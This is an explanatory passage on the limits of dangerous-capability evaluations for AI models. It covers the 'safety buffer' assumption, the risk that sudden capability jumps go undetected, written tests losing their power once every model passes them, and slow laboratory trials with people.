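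The tests are a weaker guide to the next model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that companies look for simpler abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. If a model lacks them, the company assumes that somewhat stronger models will be safe too, a margin sometimes called a "safety buffer". The paper considers this assumption unjustified, because a dangerous ability might appear without the expected warning signs, or a breakthrough might carry a model past the whole buffer between two tests. In November 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in advance.

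As models improve, a company will also find it harder to rule out dangerous capabilities. A written test can show that a weak model is harmless, but once every new model passes it, the test no longer separates the dangerous models from the rest. Trials with people working in laboratories are more informative but slow. By the time Hong and colleagues published the results of the biology trial, newer models had replaced the ones it tested.
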